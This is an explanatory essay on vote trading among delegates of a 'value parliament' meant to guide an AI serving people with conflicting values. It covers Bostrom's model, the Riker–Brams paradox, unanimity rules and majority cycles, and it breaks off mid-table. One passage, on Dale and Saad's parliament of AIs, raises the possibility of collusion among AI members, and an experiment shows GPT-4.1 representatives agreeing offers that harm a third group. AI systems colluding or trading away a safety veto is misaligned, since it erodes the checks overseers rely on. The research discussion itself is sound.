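# Vote trading among delegates for rival human value systems

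## Delegates, issues and votes

In vote trading, one voter gives up a vote on one question in return for another voter's vote on a different question. Legislators call it logrolling. A member who badly wants a bridge at home and hardly cares about farm prices can support a colleague's farm bill in return for a vote for the bridge. Both members gain, but people outside the deal may end up worse off. Scholars of legislatures have long disagreed about whether the practice does more good than harm.

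A similar disagreement arises in moral philosophy and AI design. One proposal for an AI that must serve people with conflicting values is to have it follow the decisions of a value parliament, an imagined assembly whose members, called delegates, each vote and bargain for one value system. Delegates are not elected and need not be separate beings. A delegate may be a program, or only a step in someone's reasoning about what a fair settlement would look like. Whether delegates may trade votes determines how far a minority's strong preferences can make up for its small numbers.

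### One person, several moral theories

Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliament in *Moral uncertainty*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias, as an answer to how a person should act when they do not know which moral theory is right. Decision theory's standard method for uncertainty about facts is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Bostrom doubted that this method carries over to moral uncertainty, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected value. Even theories that agree on counting consequences may count different things. Suppose someone divides their belief between total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive,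 might add 5 units to the total and take 2 from the average. Knowing the probability of each theory does not help much, since neither theory fixes how much total happiness a unit of average happiness is worth.

The model that Bostrom developed with his colleague Toby Ord avoids the conversion. Each theory gets delegates in a parliament in proportion to its credence, the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom added that the delegates should bargain as if an option's chance of adoption equalled its share of the votes, so that a bare majority cannot ignore everyone else. In his example, a person gives 10 per cent credence to total utilitarianism and 90 per cent to moral egoism, the view that one ought to look after oneself. This person would live mostly selfishly but might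 donate some income to research on existential risks, those that could end humanity or wreck its future.

The outcome in that example depends mainly on bargaining. With a tenth of the seats, the utilitarian delegates would lose every contested vote. They get their donation by conceding the many issues that matter little to them in exchange for support on the one that matters enormously. So something very like vote trading was in the model from the start, though Bostrom did not say what kinds of deal he would permit. He called the model "a kind of metaphor" and conceded that it was under-determined. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a later comment in which he named two of the gaps. He had no rule for who sets the agenda, and he wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but could not fully define it.

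Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller statement twelve years after the post, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They trace the idea to a suggestion that Bostrom made in 2006, and they state explicitly that delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another. In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a view that counts only human welfare, which favours the pork pie. She gives 30 per cent to a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not of clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent to a view that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The last 20 per cent goes to a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows her likeliest theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which two views with a combined 50 per cent allow. Newberry and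 Ord think that her parliament would settle on the curry, because it is the only dish to which no delegate strongly objects. They admit that this is a reasonable guess about the bargaining and that the example has too little structure for a proof.

Dinner is a single decision, so delegates have little to bargain over. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave an extreme example, in which the only choice is between two options. On the first theory, option A is vastly worse than option B. On the second, A is very slightly better, and the second theory is very slightly more probable. There is no compromise option, and no other issue on which the first theory's delegates could offer a concession. The parliament picks A, which looks like a bad result.

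Newberry and Ord raise a related problem. If a parliament takes decisions one at a time, its delegates cannot concede an early decision they consider trivial in exchange for a later one they consider momentous. The person may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Bargaining over all of life's decisions at once would avoid this, but nobody could solve a problem that large. For vote trading to work, a parliament therefore needs to consider several issues at the same time.

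### Many people, one AI

An AI that serves a large public faces a different sort of conflict, which can arise even when everyone is certain of their own values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people value conflicting things, so if "human values" means whatever everybody values, the set is effectively empty. Instructions that rely on words all sides accept, such as "justice" or "welfare", are too general to steer a system.

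Several AI safety papers propose a moral parliament. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains an early sketch in which software sub-agents submit decisions to an internal moral parliament that considers the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders, and a component that is unsure of its judgment can ask human stakeholders for help. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AIs could emulate a parliament of stakeholders and draw on their different moral views to make decisions in real time. In an example from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), if people think that utilitarianism has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30 per cent each, the AI simulates delegates in those proportions.

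In that last version, the delegates stand for stakeholders, but each theory's share of seats still depends on how likely it is to be true. For an AI that answers to many people, the natural change is to allocate seats by the number of people who hold each value system. Seats are then easier to allocate, since surveys can at least try to count adherents, while nobody knows how to measure the probability that a moral theory such as Kant's is true. This change also shifts the parliament's purpose from handling one person's moral uncertainty to sharing influence among people, because a value system with twice the adherents gets twice the delegates even if it is no more likely to be correct.

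*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay about what a powerful AI should aim at, warns against applying intuitions about delegates for moral theories to delegates for groups of people, mainly because some people are hostile to others. It would be surprising to find a person who takes two moral theories seriously when one demands that the other be harmed. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want others to suffer, and a bargaining procedure that works among theories may give them a way to bring that about. For vote trading, the difference in who loses seems as important. The loser in a deal between theories is a theory that one person only partly believes, while the losers in a deal between groups are people who may never have agreed to it.

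Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament of AIs as a safety device rather than a way to represent a public. They worry that a clever argument against some human value, such as the argument that evolution gave it to us for reasons unconnected with moral truth, could lead a powerful AI to change its mind disastrously. They therefore propose giving power only to a group of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, which can act only when agreement is high. In their toy version, three copies of GPT-4 learn to answer as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Dale and Saad leave open whether the members may debate and make deals before they vote. Allowing this might make the parliament's decisions easier for human overseers to follow, but it might also lead to groupthink, collusion and undue influence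 for some members. A parliament meant to share influence fairly has more to gain from vote trading than a safety device that relies on one stubborn member saying no, since that member could trade away its vote.

The parliament resembles an older proposal in AI theory. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their improved wishes agree. He held that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a slight, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, cites Bostrom's model in support of the same idea. On this view, if a minority would strongly oppose cruelty to animals and hardly anyone else would gain much from it,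 the minority should prevail without having to seize control of the AI.

The two proposals fit together fairly easily. Extrapolation, the imagined improvement of people's knowledge and judgment, determines what the delegates want, and the parliament decides what happens when those wants still conflict. Yudkowsky originally planned for the AI to leave such conflicts alone. In Arbital's example, it protects people from extinction but stays out of their choice of pizza toppings. This works for pizza, but a widely shared AI assistant must either keep records of its users' questions or not, and either choice displeases somebody.

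### Three settings for a shared assistant

Suppose a value parliament must decide on three settings for an assistant that everyone uses. It has three delegations of equal size: religious traditionalists (A), animal-welfare advocates (B) and civil libertarians (C). Each delegation votes as a bloc. Setting P makes the assistant decline by default to mock religion, Q makes it mention animal suffering when a user asks for a meat recipe, and R prevents it from keeping a record of users' questions. Each setting is an issue, meaning a yes-or-no proposal that the parliament votes on separately.

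The table gives invented values for what each delegation gains or loses if a setting passes. A rejected setting is worth 0 to everyone. The same convention appears in the LessWrong discussion's sketch of a parliament with 100 members and ten bills.

| Setting | A: traditionalists | B: animal welfare | C: civil libertarians | Vote (for–against) | Sum if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: declines by default to mock religion | +5 | −1 | −2 | 1–2, fails | +2 |
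| Q: mentions animal suffering with meat recipes | −1 | +5 | −2 | 1–2, fails | +2 |
| R: keeps no record of questions | −1 | −1 | +5 | 1–2, fails | +3 |

The sign of a number shows which side a delegation takes, and its size shows intensity, or how much the delegation cares. A's +5 on P and −1 on Q mean that the traditionalists would accept Q, and up to four more losses of that size, to get P. Majority rule uses only the signs. A setting passes if more delegates vote for it than against it, so with delegations of equal size, any two can outvote the third.

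Adding up a delegation's numbers across settings assumes that its preferences are separable, meaning that its view on one issue does not depend on how the others turn out. It also assumes that the strength of each view stays the same. Real preferences are often not separable. Civil libertarians might dislike Q because they suspect that the assistant is noting who eats meat, but stop minding it once R guarantees that nobody keeps a record. Their −2 on Q would then be wrong in any combination that includes R. The example assumes that the issues do not interact in this way.

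If every delegate votes its own view on every issue, all three settings fail by two to one. This is the untraded result, and it leaves every delegation with 0. Each delegation cares intensely about one setting but is outvoted on it by the other two delegations, which care much less about it.

One common way to judge whether another outcome would be better is to check whether it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one delegate better off and none worse off. Adopting all three settings would be a Pareto improvement. The traditionalists would get 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, the animal-welfare advocates −1 + 5 − 1 = 3, and the civil libertarians −2 − 2 + 5 = 1. Separate majority votes cannot reach that outcome, because two of the three delegations oppose each setting on its own.

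The second yardstick is the utilitarian sum, the total of all delegates' gains and losses. It is 0 for the untraded result and 7 with all three settings in place, so in this case the yardsticks agree. But the sum requires much more information, because it assumes that all delegates' gains can be measured on one scale. If C's numbers were all ten times as large, no vote would change and adopting all three settings would still be a Pareto improvement, but the sum for P alone would fall from +2 to −16. Newberry and Ord point out that there is no widely accepted method for putting different moral theories on one scale, and they consider it an advantage of the parliament that it doesn't need one. Delegates get their power from their seats, and they cannot increase it by claiming that every issue is extremely important.

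Pareto improvements may also be very scarce. According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, no action by a powerful AI could be a Pareto improvement for a large group of humans, because anything it does, including nothing, makes things worse for somebody. A parliament with three delegations conceals this because each delegation's score, such as the traditionalists' +3, summarises many people, some of whom presumably disagree with their delegation. An improvement for every delegation is weaker than an improvement for every person, but it is probably the most that a parliament of delegations can aim for.

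Majority rule can miss such gains, and it can also cause serious harm. The same essay describes a majority of 51 per cent that agrees about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that always chooses the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote would hurt the minority. Ordinary politics offers some protection, since few people would risk a civil war over a mild preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

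Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, reports a much milder version from games in which the language model GPT-4.1 represented three groups with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. When an offer needed all three votes, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The experiment covered only a dozen artificial games with a single model, and the representatives voted on whole plans, so they could not trade votes across issues. The games still illustrate how easily two representatives can agree on something that harms a third, and how much a veto can block.

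In the assistant example, nobody wants to harm anyone. The only problem is that the votes show which side each delegation takes but not how much it cares. When a parliament has several issues to decide, a delegation can show how much it cares by giving up a vote on an issue that matters little to it in order to gain one on an issue that matters a lot. Should the delegates be allowed to do this?

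## From a single trade to the Riker–Brams paradox

Until the 1960s most scholars disapproved of vote trading. According to Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, many political scientists regarded it as a devious way to frustrate the will of the majority. The word "logrolling" once described neighbours who swapped labour to clear land or build houses, and it became a reproach only in politics. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, went through a dictionary's examples of political use from 1812 to 1949 and found the word pejorative in every one.

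### Votes for those who care most

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) defended vote trading in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They objected that majority rule gives a person who passionately opposes a measure the same weight as a person who mildly favours it. If the passionate opponent could offer the mild supporter something in return for a vote, both would be better off by their own preferences. Over many issues, trading would shift votes towards whoever cares most about each one. A voter should keep bargaining, they said, until the harm to him from supporting one more measure he mildly dislikes equals the benefit he expects from the support he gets in return.

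In their example, a national referendum might conceivably deny Southern Democrats free radio time, because 51 per cent of voters could favour the idea without caring much about it. Congress would never pass such a measure, because the members under threat would promise their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it. Voters in a referendum can't protect themselves this way, since each has little to trade, doesn't know which questions will come up next, and votes in secret, so nobody can check whether he kept a bargain.

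Trading doesn't always change the result. If the majority cares at least as much as the minority, it wins with or without trading. To win by trading, the minority has to care so much more that it will give up enough votes elsewhere to win over the majority's least committed members. The majority's more committed members can also make counteroffers.

Buchanan and Tullock also imagined a township with the same problem as the shared assistant. Its 100 farmers reach the state highways by local roads. Four or five farmers depend on each road, and all 100 pay for every repair through their taxes. If they vote on one repair at a time, every road decays, because about 95 farmers would be paying for a road they don't use. Once the farmers can promise to support each other's repairs, the roads get repaired.

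Other scholars, including the sociologist James Coleman in 1966, took up the idea. Its appeal comes from an analogy with markets, which allocate goods according to how much people want them. If voters could trade votes as freely as goods, those who care more about a decision could get more influence over it and compensate the rest. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) describes this as a long-standing conjecture among economists and political scientists.

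### One trade between two delegations

Suppose that, in the shared assistant example, the traditionalists (A) give the animal-welfare advocates (B) their vote on Q, the meat-recipe setting, in exchange for B's vote on P, the setting about mocking religion. A then controls two of the three votes on P, and B controls two of the three on Q, so both settings pass. R, the setting on record-keeping, still fails. A gets 5 − 1 = 4 and B gets −1 + 5 = 4. The civil libertarians (C), who took no part in the trade, get −2 − 2 = −4. The total is +4, compared with 0 without the trade.

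So far this is what Buchanan and Tullock predicted. Each vote went to the delegation that cared more about the issue, and the total rose. Now suppose C loses 5 on each of P and Q instead of 2.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraded: nothing passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q pass, C loses 2 on each | +4 | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| P and Q pass, C loses 5 on each | +4 | +4 | −10 | −2 |

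A and B gain exactly as much from the trade as before, so they will make it just as readily. But the sum is now −2. The traders' joint gain is 8, so the trade raises the sum only if C loses less than 4 per setting. The votes don't show how much C loses, because C votes against P and Q whether it stands to lose 2 or 5.

C's loss is an external cost, a loss that a trade imposes on delegates who took no part in it. Any of the three delegations could bear one. With the original numbers, if A had traded votes on P and R with C instead, A would have got 4, C would have got 3, and B would have got −2. Every delegation therefore has a reason to make a deal before the other two do.

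Buchanan and Tullock described external costs in the second half of their township example. A farmer who wants his road repaired needs a majority of 51, so he must support repairs to the roads of 50 others. He weighs the taxes he will pay for those repairs against the benefit of his own, but ignores the taxes that the other 49 farmers will pay for his road. The other farmers reason the same way and make overlapping bargains, so the township repairs every road to a higher standard, and at greater expense, than the farmers who live along it would think worthwhile if they had to bear the full cost. Hardly any of them wants this result, even though each behaves rationally.

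Another chapter of the book, *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, gives a numerical example of the waste. Three people each own a third of the group's wealth, and road repairs return only five-sixths of what they cost. Two of the people form a majority, tax everyone and repair their own roads. Each of the two then has 5/12, up from 4/12, and the third person has nothing. The group's total has fallen from 1 to 5/6. The majority would gain from any project that returned more than two-thirds of its cost, so up to a third of the group's wealth can be lost this way. If the three could pay each other directly, the third person could pay the other two to drop the project, since it costs him more than it earns them.

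### Why both votes must be pivotal

Votes also differ from goods like bread because a vote is worth something only if it changes a result, which depends on how everyone else votes. Riker and Brams concluded that for both voters in a two-person trade to come out strictly ahead, each must give up a pivotal vote, one whose change would reverse the result on an issue.

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a survey of the theory, states this as a lemma. The proof is short. A delegate's gains and losses depend on which issues pass, so a trade that changes no result benefits neither party. Giving a vote to someone who agrees with the giver changes no result, because the new owner casts it the same way. A transferred vote can therefore change a result only when the two traders disagree on that issue, and the change always goes against the giver. Someone who gives up a pivotal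 vote can gain from the trade only if another result changes in their favour, which requires the other trader to give up a pivotal vote too.

Miller lists the resulting conditions for a trade between two voters:

- They take opposite sides on two issues.
- Each is in the majority on one of the issues and in the minority on the other.
- Each cares more about the issue on which he is in the minority.
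- Each is pivotal in his majority.

A and B meet all four conditions. They disagree on both P and Q. A is alone in favour of P and in the majority against Q, and it cares five times as much about P. The reverse is true of B. Both settings fail by two to one, so a single changed vote reverses either result.

The conditions are also why C can't repair the damage with a later trade of its own. C would like A's vote on R, which would be pivotal, but has nothing to offer in return. A already holds two votes on P and B holds two on Q, so C's votes on those settings no longer affect the outcome, and C is already outvoted on R. C therefore can't trade, even though it cares intensely about an issue, as the efficiency argument requires.

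Intensity alone, then, does not attract votes, which limits how far trading can make up for small numbers. In a parliament of 101 delegates that splits 60 to 41 on an issue, no single vote is pivotal, and ten members of the majority would have to switch to change the result. A trade there requires blocs that vote together, as the three delegations do, or a deal among a larger group. A small delegation whose votes never decide anything has nothing to trade, however strongly it feels. Coleman had noticed in 1966 that a proposal's value to a trader must reflect who has power over it, but according to Casella and Macé he did not extend this idea to pivotal votes.

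The lemma relies on separable preferences, and Miller gives a counterexample without them. Nine voters decide two bills, and two voters on the same side of both bills can still gain by changing their votes together.

### Six proposals and three trades

In the assistant example, a trade between two delegations hurts the third. Riker and Brams showed that a series of such trades can hurt everybody. In their example, three voters decide six proposals by majority vote. The table shows how much each proposal is worth to each voter if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0.

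| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters and one opponent, so without trading all six pass and each voter gets a payoff of 2. But each voter strongly dislikes two of the proposals, and he can trade votes to try to defeat them.

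Voters 2 and 3 trade first. Voter 2 gives voter 3 his vote on X, and voter 3 gives voter 2 his vote on Y. Voter 3 opposes X and now has two votes against it, so X fails. Voter 2 defeats Y in the same way. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 to him to avoid a loss of 4 on the other. Voter 1 wanted both proposals and loses 3 on each.

Voter 1 then trades his vote on W for voter 2's vote on Z, and both proposals fail. Finally, voter 3 trades his vote on T for voter 1's vote on V, and those two proposals also fail.

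| Stage | Proposals that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | X, Y, W, Z, T, V | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade X for Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade W for Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade T for V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the three trades, both traders gain 2 and the voter outside the deal loses 6. After all three, every voter has gained 4 from two trades and lost 6 from the one that left them out, so everyone is 2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

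Each voter compares only his own totals, 2 and 0, and prefers the 2. The result therefore doesn't need a common scale for the three voters, unlike the −2 in the assistant example. This makes the three-voter example unusually hard to dismiss for a parliament of moral outlooks.

This result depends on some assumptions about how trading works. Voters trade in pairs and physically exchange their ballots, so nobody can break a promise. They also judge each trade as if the parliament were going to vote immediately afterwards. The three trades are one of several sequences possible with the same numbers, and another leaves two voters ahead and the third far behind. The table is therefore proof that trading can make everyone worse off, but not that it always will. It also doesn't cover trades among larger groups, which might undo the damage.

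### Why nobody holds back

It seems voters who could foresee the outcome of the trades would refuse to start. Suppose the only trades available are the three above, and voters 2 and 3 are deciding whether to make theirs. The table gives their totals, with voter 2's first.

| Other trades that take place | Voters 2 and 3 trade | They abstain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade W for Z | 6 and −2 | 4 and −4 |
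| Voters 1 and 3 trade T for V | −2 and 6 | −4 and 4 |
| Both | 0 and 0 | −2 and −2 |

In every row, trading leaves each member of the pair 2 better off than abstaining, so foresight doesn't help. If the pair expects the others to trade, abstaining leaves each of them on −2 instead of 0, while voter 1 gets 6. If it expects the others to abstain, trading gives each of them 4 instead of 2. The other two pairs face the same choice. A single voter who refuses all deals does no better. If voter 1 stays out, voters 2 and 3 still trade and he ends on −4.

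The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. Riker and Brams called their result "strictly a Prisoners' Dilemma". One difference matters for a parliament. The suspects usually end up worse off because they can't make a binding agreement. The voters here can make binding agreements, but only in pairs, and those agreements cause the damage.

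Buchanan and Tullock had already considered whether the farmers would hold back once they saw that everyone else would copy them, and thought they would not. Whoever moves first gains in the short run, and holding back makes sense only for a farmer who believes that all the others will do the same, which would require "complete mutual trust". A farmer may never gain by holding back under the existing rules, but he may well gain by supporting a change in the rules, since the new rules would bind everyone. By the same reasoning, three voters who expected all three trades to happen would vote unanimously to ban them, but would still make them if the ban failed.

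### Occasional and systematic trading

Riker and Brams thought that sporadic vote trading was probably good for society and that the paradox threatened when trading became systematic. They did not conclude that legislatures should stamp out logrolling. One of their aims was to explain a real failure that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described in a 1935 book on American tariffs. He argued that the tariff's drafters set out to favour a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many that the policy lost its logic.

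Their own table does little to support the favourable half of this conclusion. The first trade gives two voters 2 each and leaves the third 6 worse off, so that trade alone lowers the utilitarian sum from 6 to 4. Each later trade also lowers the sum by 2, and these trades spread the external cost until everybody has borne some of it.

The result reverses if every 3 in the table is changed to a 1. Each proposal still passes by two votes to one, but each voter now gets −2 if all six pass. The same three trades are still profitable for the traders, who give up 2 to escape 4, but the outsider now loses 2 in each trade instead of 6. After all three trades, every proposal fails and all three voters are better off, with 0 instead of −2.

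In both versions, the traders jointly gain 4, but the outsider loses more than that in only one of them. Because the example is symmetrical, a trade that lowers the sum when one pair makes it will leave everyone worse off when every pair does the same, and a trade that raises the sum will leave everyone better off. How often delegates trade matters less than how much their trades harm others. The distinction between occasional and systematic trading would make more sense if delegates made their best trades first and then moved on to trades that gained them little and hurt outsiders a lot. That is plausible in a real legislature, but the table doesn't include it.

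The favourable case depends on the three voters taking turns as the outsider, so that their gains and losses even out. In a parliament with permanent delegations, A and B might always trade with each other and leave C out. C's losses would then accumulate, and the positive sum would not compensate the people C represents.

### The paradox under a unanimity rule

An obvious remedy for external costs is to give everyone a veto, so that each delegate can block any loss that others arrange. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only a rule requiring everyone's consent frees a person from all expectation of such costs.

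Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the opposite paradox under a unanimity rule. Trades that would benefit the whole group are not worthwhile for the individuals who would have to make them, and the benefit goes to the voter who stays out.

We can see how this happens in the Riker–Brams numbers. Suppose each of the six proposals needs all three votes. Each has one opponent, so all six fail and everyone gets 0. If all six passed, everyone would get 2. To get there through trades between pairs, voter 3 would have to give up his veto on X in exchange for voter 2 giving up his on Y. Both proposals would then pass. Voter 3 would lose 4 on X and gain 2 on Y, for a net loss of 2. Voter 2 would also lose 2, while voter 1, who took no part in the trade, would gain 6. Three such trades would leave everyone with 2, but no pair wants to make any of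 them.

Under majority rule, delegates are tempted to trade votes when they would do better not to. Under unanimity, trading would help the group, but no delegate wants to make the sacrifice. Uslaner and Davis therefore called the Riker–Brams example a prisoner's dilemma, though not of the classical type, in which cooperating benefits the group and defecting benefits the individual. Their own unanimity example is of the classical type, with trading as the cooperative choice. So giving every delegate a veto prevents external costs, but pairs of delegates may still fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them.

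Uslaner and Davis also concluded that the original paradox is inescapable except under very restrictive conditions. They proved necessary and sufficient conditions for vote trading to be Pareto optimal, given certain assumptions about how voters' values are distributed. They were hopeful about real legislatures, arguing that where trading can benefit everyone, members should learn from experience how to avoid the paradox.

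In support, Uslaner and Davis cited laboratory studies in which people played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and the share of cooperative choices approached 70 per cent. These results conflict with Buchanan and Tullock's view that the evidence against such restraint was overwhelming. But restraint is much easier between two people who play repeatedly and can punish each other than in a township of 100. Uslaner and Davis also pointed to interviews with members of the US House of Representatives, in which 15 of 22 newcomers (68 per cent) and 17 of 21 longer-serving members (81 per cent) said that they would trade votes. With so few people interviewed, that difference is weak evidence. Even a real difference would show only that experienced members are more willing to trade, not that they have learned to avoid harmful trades.

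### What defenders of logrolling replied

Tullock and the economist Peter Bernholz debated the article with Riker and Brams in the *American Political Science Review* in 1974, and the argument has continued since. One defence of vote trading accepts that it can end badly but blames majority rule. *Earmarks*, a 2018 article in *American Affairs*, makes this defence. It argues for bringing back earmarks, which are spending provisions for a particular member's district and which the US Congress banned in 2011.

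*Earmarks* presents the Riker–Brams argument as one about public money. Each representative wants spending at home that other districts pay for, logrolling lets all of them have it, and total spending ends up far too high. The paper argues that majority rule produces this waste with or without trading, because any 51 districts out of 100 can ignore the costs they impose on the other 49. Logrolling reduces the problem by giving the minority a way to resist the worst measures. The paper recommends fixing the total budget first and allowing trading only within it.

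This is a fair reply to the township example. The remaining farmers pay for the majority's roads because the majority can outvote them, and a spending limit would hold down the waste. It is a weaker reply to the table of six proposals, where majority rule without trading gave each voter 2 and trading reduced this to 0. Majority rule is still part of the cause, since the outsider could have blocked the changes under a unanimity rule. But a ban on trading would have been enough to keep each voter at 2.

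The remedy also doesn't suit a value parliament very well. A budget works for roads because every road costs money, but the three settings of the shared assistant have no common quantity like money that a parliament could cap. Buchanan and Tullock saw a similar limit in their own example. They wrote that the farmers might agree on a formula for when to repair a road, but that no formula could weigh irrigation in the American West against aid to Israel.

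Another defence of trading is that it usually turns out well. According to American Affairs, a 1972 simulation by Dennis Mueller, Geoffrey Philpotts and Jaroslav Vanek found that logrolling brings a group very close to a Pareto optimal outcome in nearly all cases. The gains were largest when the assembly was almost evenly divided and the two sides had very different interests. Riker and Brams produced a single example with carefully chosen numbers, so evidence about how often trading works is a reasonable answer to it.

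Pareto optimality is a low standard, though. In the assistant example, the outcome after A and B trade is Pareto optimal, because every other combination of settings would leave A or B with less than 4. It is still Pareto optimal when C's losses rise to 10 and the sum falls to −2. Trading could therefore reach a Pareto optimal outcome in every run of a simulation while C loses heavily each time.

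Buchanan and Tullock's own defence was more modest. They admitted that a voter can expect to be on the winning side in only slightly more than half of the measures that pass through bargaining, and must bear part of the cost of the rest. But they argued that the average voter in a series of referendums fares no better, because the trouble comes from a rule that lets the majority impose its decisions without compensating anyone. They also described a case where trading helps. If a minority of farmers cares intensely about the condition of all the township's roads, and the majority is fairly indifferent, the higher standard that logrolling produces may suit the township better than the one farmers would choose by voting honestly on each repair. In a value parliament, C's position would be much easier to defend if it cared most about the assistant as a whole, not the one setting that A and B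 refuse it.

*Logrolling* (1996), a chapter in a handbook of public choice, the economic study of politics, reported that scholars had still reached no consensus on whether logrolling does more good than harm overall. Casella and Macé count the Riker–Brams result among the few undisputed conclusions about vote trading. Because trades affect people who take no part in them, we cannot assume that trading will improve welfare.

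Coleman, one of the defenders, partly agreed. Riker and Brams report that he said in 1966 that counting the costs to outsiders would need a much longer calculation than the one he offered. He did such a calculation in 1969 and concluded that vote trading was profitable only under "absolutely free and frictionless political exchange". Under those conditions, outsiders could join the bargaining at no cost. The civil libertarians, who stand to lose 10, could offer A and B up to 10 to call off a trade that is worth only 8 to the two of them. But delegates in the parliament can offer only votes, and once A and B have traded, C has no vote that either of them needs.

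## Whether trading comes to rest, and on what outcome

In the Riker–Brams example, trading stops after three trades because no pair of voters can gain from another. Trading may not always stop, since each trade changes which issues pass and can give other delegates a reason to trade. Riker and Brams suspected that trading would stop only if delegates had to trade in pairs. If the delegates in a value parliament never finished trading, the AI would have no decision to follow.

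Gordon Tullock had been more optimistic. Casella and Macé find two claims in his early articles and in an appendix he wrote for *The Calculus of Consent*. The first is that vote trading leads to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Condorcet winner is the combination of decisions that would beat every other combination in a majority vote between the two. Sometimes there isn't one, because different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tullock's second claim is that where trading is normal, this "problem of the cyclical majority vanishes".

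### Majorities that go round in a circle

The earlier shared-assistant example has a majority cycle of this kind. The table shows what three of the possible outcomes are worth to the traditionalists (A), the animal-welfare advocates (B) and the civil libertarians (C).

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q pass | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| Only Q passes | −1 | +5 | −2 |

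A and B both prefer passing P and Q to passing nothing. B and C both prefer passing Q alone to passing P and Q, since each of them loses from P. A and C both prefer passing nothing to passing Q alone, since each of them loses from Q, and this returns the parliament to where it started. Whichever of the three outcomes it chooses, two delegations prefer another. Each delegation's preferences are consistent, but the majorities form a circle because a different pair makes up the majority at each step.

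### Only the untraded result can be the Condorcet winner

R. E. Park's 1967 reply to Coleman contained an argument that undermines Tullock's first claim, and Joseph Kadane derived the same result independently in 1972. The argument applies to any combination of decisions in which at least one issue goes against its majority. If preferences are separable, reversing only that decision makes everyone in the majority on that issue better off, whatever the other decisions are. A majority therefore prefers the new combination, so the old one can't be the Condorcet winner. This rules out every combination except the untraded result, in which every issue goes the majority's way.

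The argument applies even to outcomes that everybody likes. Adopting all three of the assistant's settings gives the delegations 3, 3 and 1, so they would all prefer this to the untraded result. But A and B oppose R and would rather have only P and Q, which gives each of them 4. The untraded result also loses to P and Q, so this parliament has no Condorcet winner.

Trading can therefore preserve the Condorcet winner or return to it, but it can't reach one that separate votes have missed. Buchanan and Tullock valued trading because it lets a minority that cares a lot defeat a majority that cares little. Whenever that happens, the parliament ends up with something other than the Condorcet winner. People who support trading for this reason may not mind, because the Condorcet test counts how many delegates prefer an outcome and ignores how strongly they prefer it. But they can't also promise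 that trading will carry out the will of the majority.

### Whether trades and cycles go together

Park's argument also affects the second claim. If a deal would leave a majority of delegates better off than the untraded result, then the untraded result loses a majority vote, no Condorcet winner exists, and there must be a cycle. This nearly reverses what Tullock had said, since deals that benefit a majority are possible only where majority preferences already cycle. According to Miller, Park's paper attracted little attention, and about half a dozen scholars rediscovered its basic result in the 1970s.

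Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and claimed to prove that vote trading and cyclical majorities require exactly the same preferences. He meant that instability follows logically wherever members can exchange votes, not that real legislatures cycle frantically. Ferejohn (1974), in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*, had argued that there was no such logical link. He also complained that scholars agreed on so few definitions that most of their arguments were ambiguous.

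Miller's overview includes two examples that nearly settle the dispute. Each has five voters and two proposals, D and E. Miller gives only each voter's ranking of the outcomes, and the numbers in the table are one set that produces those rankings.

| Example and proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Vote |
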